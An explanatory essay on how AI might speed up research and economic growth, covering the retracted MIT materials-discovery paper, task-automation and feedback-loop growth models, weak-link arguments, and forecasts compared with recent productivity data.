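For about six months, one paper seemed to provide direct evidence that AI's suggestions lead to finished products. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), circulated it in November 2024. It described a large US company that had supposedly given an AI tool for discovering materials to 1,018 scientists in random order. The abstract, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, reported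 that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, and that patent filings rose by 39% and new products by 17%.

The study's result was very convenient. The study was large and randomised, and followed ideas from suggestion to product. The gains shrank at each stage, as one would expect if later stages were bottlenecks. According to the paper, AI automated 57% of the work of generating ideas, and scientists spent more time evaluating its suggestions. The best scientists nearly doubled their output because they could tell which suggestions were promising, while the bottom third gained little and wasted resources on materials that didn't work.

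*Nature* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the paper, and the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it. People cited it as evidence that AI was already speeding up laboratory science and that it made expert judgement more valuable.

In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin or reliability of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server and from consideration at a leading economics journal. Acemoglu and Autor also said they no longer had confidence in the work. MIT gave no details of its review, citing student privacy, but said it spoke out because the unpublished paper was already affecting projections of AI's impact on science.

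None of its numbers should count as evidence any more, including the plausible ones. Good scientists may well get more out of AI's suggestions than weak ones do. OpenAI's finding that scientists follow up more on requests that need expertise and Schwartz's experience with experts in other fields both fit this. But neither compares strong and weak scientists or comes close to measuring a doubling.

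No similar study appears to have replaced the paper. The social science trial is properly randomised, but its participants work with data sets rather than in laboratories, and it has so far found an increase in projects but not in papers. Codreanu and colleagues list four 2026 studies of AlphaFold 2's effects, which concern laboratory science but cover only one tool. A company that introduces AI to its laboratories a few teams at a time could carry out the experiment that the paper claimed to report, but it would need to let outsiders check the data.

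## From faster research to economic growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy rest mostly on models because there is so little direct evidence from laboratories. These models combine the idea production function with an equation for making goods, and their results differ widely. In one simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. In another, Americans are only 13% richer in 2060 than they would have been with constant growth. The models' equations have a lot in common, and most of the gap comes from how fast machines take over people's tasks and from the value of r, the returns to research.

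### Automating research one task at a time

Most of these models build on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017). In its model, production consists of many tasks, the elasticity of substitution σ between tasks is below 1, and machines take over the tasks one by one. People then move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets more labour.

Applied to research, suppose that machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, and that there is plenty of capital to run them. In the long run:

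growth of technology = r × (automation rate / (1 − σ) + growth in the number of researchers)

With r and σ both at 0.5 and the number of researchers growing by 1% a year, technology grows by 0.5% a year without automation. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks every year, technology grows by 2.5% a year. Growth is still 2.5% after a century, when machines do 87% of what people used to do. This is one explanation of how automation could continue for so long while growth stayed steady.

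Growth can explode once machines do the last tasks too, but this depends on which tasks those are. Suppose machines do all the research while people still help to make goods. Research effort then consists of capital, which in the long run grows as fast as technology. A 1% improvement in technology leads to 1% more capital, and together they raise the rate of discovery by λ + θ percent. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ + θ exceeds 1, which is equivalent to r exceeding 1 when θ is below 1.

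If machines also make all the goods, any r above zero is enough, because machines then build more machines and each new idea speeds this up. Trammell and Korinek likewise find, in a review of models of full automation, that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

Economy-wide estimates of r are low. A common choice, based on the work of Bloom and colleagues, is λ = 1 and θ = −2, which gives r = 1/3. At that value, even fully automated research would not make growth explode unless machines also took over ordinary production.

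### How software, chips and the rest of the economy feed one another

A single r for the whole economy hides large differences between fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Better AI software speeds up research on chips, for example, and better chips can run more AI. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

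A much simpler version with three sectors shows why the loops reinforce one another. Let the supply of AI labour be the efficiency of AI software, times the quality of chips, times the number of chips, with the number of chips growing as fast as the economy. Set σ between AI and human researchers to 1. If AI labour rises by 1%, technology in each sector eventually rises by AI's share of that sector's research times the sector's r. All three gains then add to the supply of AI labour, so growth accelerates with no increase in people if:

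software (AI's share × r) + chips (AI's share × r) + everything else (AI's share × r) > 1

This example uses an r of 0.96 for software, which Ho and Whitfill calculated for OpenAI. For chips, the naive method gives an r of about 5, since the number of components on a chip grew by roughly 35% a year while research effort grew by 7%. For everything else, r is a third. If AI does all the software research and nothing else, the total is 0.96 and progress slowly fades. If it also does 5% of the research in the other two sectors, the total is 0.96 + 0.25 + 0.02, or 1.23.

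So a small amount of automation outside software can have a large effect, nearly all of it through chips. Davidson and colleagues found something similar in their own simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, combined with 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity (infinite growth in the model) within six years. The 5% is a scenario they tested, not necessarily the minimum. An earlier Forethought piece based on the same line of work estimated the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration at about 50% for software by itself, about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

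The r of 5 for chips is somewhat suspect, because it implies that automating a fifth of chip research would be enough for an explosion, even without help from software. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, and no explosion has followed. Perhaps computers always did well below a fifth of the work. Or perhaps σ is below 1, in which case the computers' contribution shrinks as they become plentiful, unless they keep taking over new tasks.

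Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks of this kind don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. But their finding doesn't settle how fast it will advance, and Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will hold back the rest.

The loops also differ in speed. A company can use better software almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction, so six years is not long for a loop that depends on new factories.

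### Weak links

The case for slower change starts from how little cheap computing has done for growth so far. Productivity has risen far less than computing power. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that an ordinary desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

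In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls the tasks that hold back the rest *weak links*. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, of 0.3, so the scarcest tasks limit output severely. Part of the evidence for a low σ is the share of US business income that goes to computers and other information technology, which rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%. A σ below 1 would explain why this share fell even though computing power kept growing very rapidly.

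Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some set of tasks and nothing else changed:

gain in output = (1 / (1 − the tasks' share of GDP))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. They put cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, at a third.

| Infinitely productive at | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
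| Software | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| All cognitive work, if the workers move to other tasks | 1.8 times | 2.25 times | 5.1 times |

The last row isn't in their paper. "Nothing else changed" means that the people who used to do the cognitive work now do no work, while the supply of nursing, building and everything else stays the same. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as their old pay implies, the exponent would become 1 / (1 − σ). At a σ of 0.3, the gain would rise from about 19% to 78%, which is still modest for unlimited intelligence. Many programmers would make poor electricians, so the actual gain is presumably somewhere between the two.

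### The simulated growth paths

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation produces new ideas, which improve machines and so lead to more automation. They fitted the model to US history in two ways.

In one version, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, in which machines have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Growth then rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above the old trend. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

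The paper is marked as preliminary, and its numbers have changed. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites an early version in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become noticeable some time after 2100. In Jones's slides for a talk in May, the slow path ended up a little higher than in March and the fast path much higher, with growth of 13% instead of 9.6%. The slow path has barely changed between versions, but the fast path is sensitive to the details.

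Whether machines ever take over the last few tasks makes surprisingly little difference for a long time. Jones and Tonetti tried three endings for each version: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of the tasks, or people's share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. On the slow path, the three endings are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines do everything and falls towards 0.5% a year if people keep 3% of the tasks.

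In the ending where people's share shrinks towards zero, the long run depends on a single measure of feedback:

feedback = r × (people's gain from ideas + capital share / (1 − capital share) × machines' gain from ideas)

A gain is the percentage improvement in people or machines when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. With an r of a third and a capital share of 36%, the slow path gives ⅓ × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13), or 0.95, which is just below the threshold of 1 above which growth explodes. The fast path gives 2.06.

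So even the "business as usual" scenario is only just below the threshold for explosive growth. Its long-run growth rate is 19% a year, and an r of 0.36 instead of 0.33 would make it explosive. People who quote the paper as evidence that AI can't transform the economy have missed this. Growth in the model is slow for many decades because it approaches its long-run rate slowly, but the eventual feedback may be very strong.

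### The speed of automation

On these paths, growth over the next few decades depends mostly on how fast machines take over tasks. As long as capital's share of income is roughly stable, output per worker grows by about:

automation rate / (1 − σ) + everything else

Jones and Tonetti estimate that 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in US business have been automated each year since 1950, and everything else comes to about −0.1%. With a σ of 0.3, that gives growth of 2.3% a year. The next table leaves out the "everything else" term.

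| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Growth at σ = 0.2 | Growth at σ = 0.3 | Growth at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (US business since 1950) | 2.1% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 4.2% (computer industry) | 5.3% | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| 20% | 25% | 29% | 40% |

Growth rises by a factor of 1.6 when σ increases from 0.2 to 0.5, and by a factor of 12 when the automation rate changes from its historical value to 20%.

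The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) disagrees with Jones mainly about this rate. It forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. Growth that fast would require an automation rate of roughly 20% a year, sustained across the whole economy. The post also argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are things like energy instead of human labour. This seems wrong, since a σ below 1 means that any scarce input limits output, whether or not that input is labour. The shift from labour to energy would still matter a lot, though, because people can build power stations faster than they can raise workers.

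AI researchers and growth economists start from very different automation rates. In Tadepalli's calibration for AI research, better algorithms alone shrink people's share of the work by about 70% a year. Jones and Tonetti have it shrinking by 1.7% a year for the whole economy. Both figures could be right, because AI research happens on computers and most of the economy doesn't. But applying the AI research figure to nursing homes, or the historical figure to AI companies, will make a forecast wrong by decades.

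The historical figure also rests on weak evidence. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each task at various dates. They call this their "heroic measurement". If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines' and people's improvement in US business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, which undermines most of the historical account they used to calibrate the slow path. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to add error margins, but consistent answers wouldn't show that ChatGPT's estimates are accurate.

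### Automating research or automating ordinary work

Erdil and Barnett (2025), in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, expect most of the economic gain from AI to come from its use in ordinary jobs throughout the economy rather than in research. One reason is that the United States spends about 3.5% of GDP on research and development, whereas workers of all kinds receive around two thirds of GDP. Another is that research calls for so many different abilities that an AI able to do all of it could probably do most other jobs too, and by then companies would already be using AI for those jobs.

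The low economy-wide r supports them. Suppose that AI multiplied research effort tenfold in every field, and that people had already done the equivalent of 25 years of research at today's pace. With λ at 1 and r at a third, technology would improve by 26% in the first two and a half years, by another 26% in the next five, and by another 26% in the ten after that. This boost would be large but would fade, whereas ordinary automation keeps adding to growth for as long as machines keep taking over new tasks.

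A tenfold rise everywhere is also a lot to ask, since in many fields machines would have to take over laboratory work.

The reply is that AI research is unlike other research. Chan and colleagues expect AI companies to automate AI research before most other work, because it is digital, has many clear measures of success and gives whoever automates it a big advantage over competitors. The companies also have better data on their own work than on anyone else's. If r for software is near or above 1, as in most estimates, the loop could then produce, much sooner than the historical automation rate suggests, AI that can do ordinary jobs. On this view, broad automation would still provide most of the gains, but automated research would determine when they arrive.

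Events in 2026 favour the reply on the order in which work is automated. AI has proved famous theorems and writes most of the code at leading AI companies, while most ordinary jobs still need the people who do them. It is much less clear whether research then brings broad automation forward. That depends on whether the abilities AI gains from optimising algorithms carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues note that earlier reviews of AI and growth mostly set this question aside.

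Some well-known low forecasts leave out research entirely. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that over ten years AI would raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.55% in total, and GDP by at most 0.9%. He explained that large changes to the process of science "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame" (quoted in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026). His estimate therefore covers AI taking over existing tasks while research carries on as before. Aghion and Bunel used much the same method with different data and got about 0.7 percentage points of extra TFP growth *a year*. Even forecasts that leave out research can therefore differ more than tenfold, depending on how many tasks they assume AI can do and how much they assume it saves on each.

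### From a faster laboratory to higher output

A discovery raises output only when people use it, and in the past that has taken a long time. Commercial power stations opened in the United States in the 1880s, but American factories did not complete the switch to electricity until the 1940s, as Rinehart (2026) told the Senate's banking committee. Rinehart relied on the economic historian Paul David, who called the change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". To benefit fully, owners had to rebuild factories laid out around a central steam engine.

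A simple calculation shows how far this kind of delay can hide an acceleration. Suppose technology has been improving by 1% a year, and each year the economy closes a tenth of the gap between the technology that exists and the technology in use. Then research permanently doubles in speed. The technology in use improves by 1.1% in the first year and by 1.4% after five, and it takes seven years to get halfway to the new rate of 2%. Someone looking only at productivity statistics could reasonably doubt for most of a decade that research had sped up.

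Several other delays come before adoption. Chan and colleagues say that even AI that outperforms people at everything may have to wait for scientific experiments, suppliers of specialised materials and regulators. A technology can also spread slowly after a successful demonstration. Charles Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which completed a desert race in 2005 and are still spreading more than 20 years later.

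Some of these delays might shrink. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did, and an AI agent that can use existing programs doesn't require anyone to rebuild an office. AI could also help with adoption by rewriting old systems or preparing applications to regulators. But faster thinking shortens only part of the time it takes to run a clinical trial or finish building a factory.

Harm from AI can arrive sooner than the benefits because AI has to strengthen nearly every link in the chain to make an economy much more productive, while someone using AI to attack the financial system needs to break only one. Jones therefore expects weak links to slow the gains from AI and possibly speed up the dangers.

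### What forecasters expected and what has happened

In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, the median expert saw a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) put the chance at 8%.

Little more than a year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is 63% of the way to a tripling, and three years remain. Both medians now look too low, especially the superforecasters'. But the doubling concerns one company and graded tasks, so a forecaster who meant the pace of the whole field could still be right.

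National statistics have moved much less. Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, wrote in November 2026 that the signs of productivity gains from AI in the United States are "debatable and not large". Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. This is the effect of spending on AI, and it would have been much the same if the data centres had turned out to be useless, so it can't be used to judge whether research has become more productive.

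The weak productivity figures are compatible with most of the forecasts. Acemoglu's upper limit is about 0.05 percentage points of TFP growth a year, far too small to detect in national data. Jones and Tonetti's slow path adds half a point over roughly fifty years. In Davidson and colleagues' model, the key variable at this stage is AI's share of software and chip research, and productivity figures contain almost no information about it.

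The data do count against one path, in which every machine in the economy already improves as fast as computers did. That path starts with growth of 4.2% a year, but US TFP grew by only 0.8% in 2025. Growth on the path then rises by about two percentage points within a few years, so even if an economy joined it late, the rise would soon appear in the statistics, allowing for any plausible delay.
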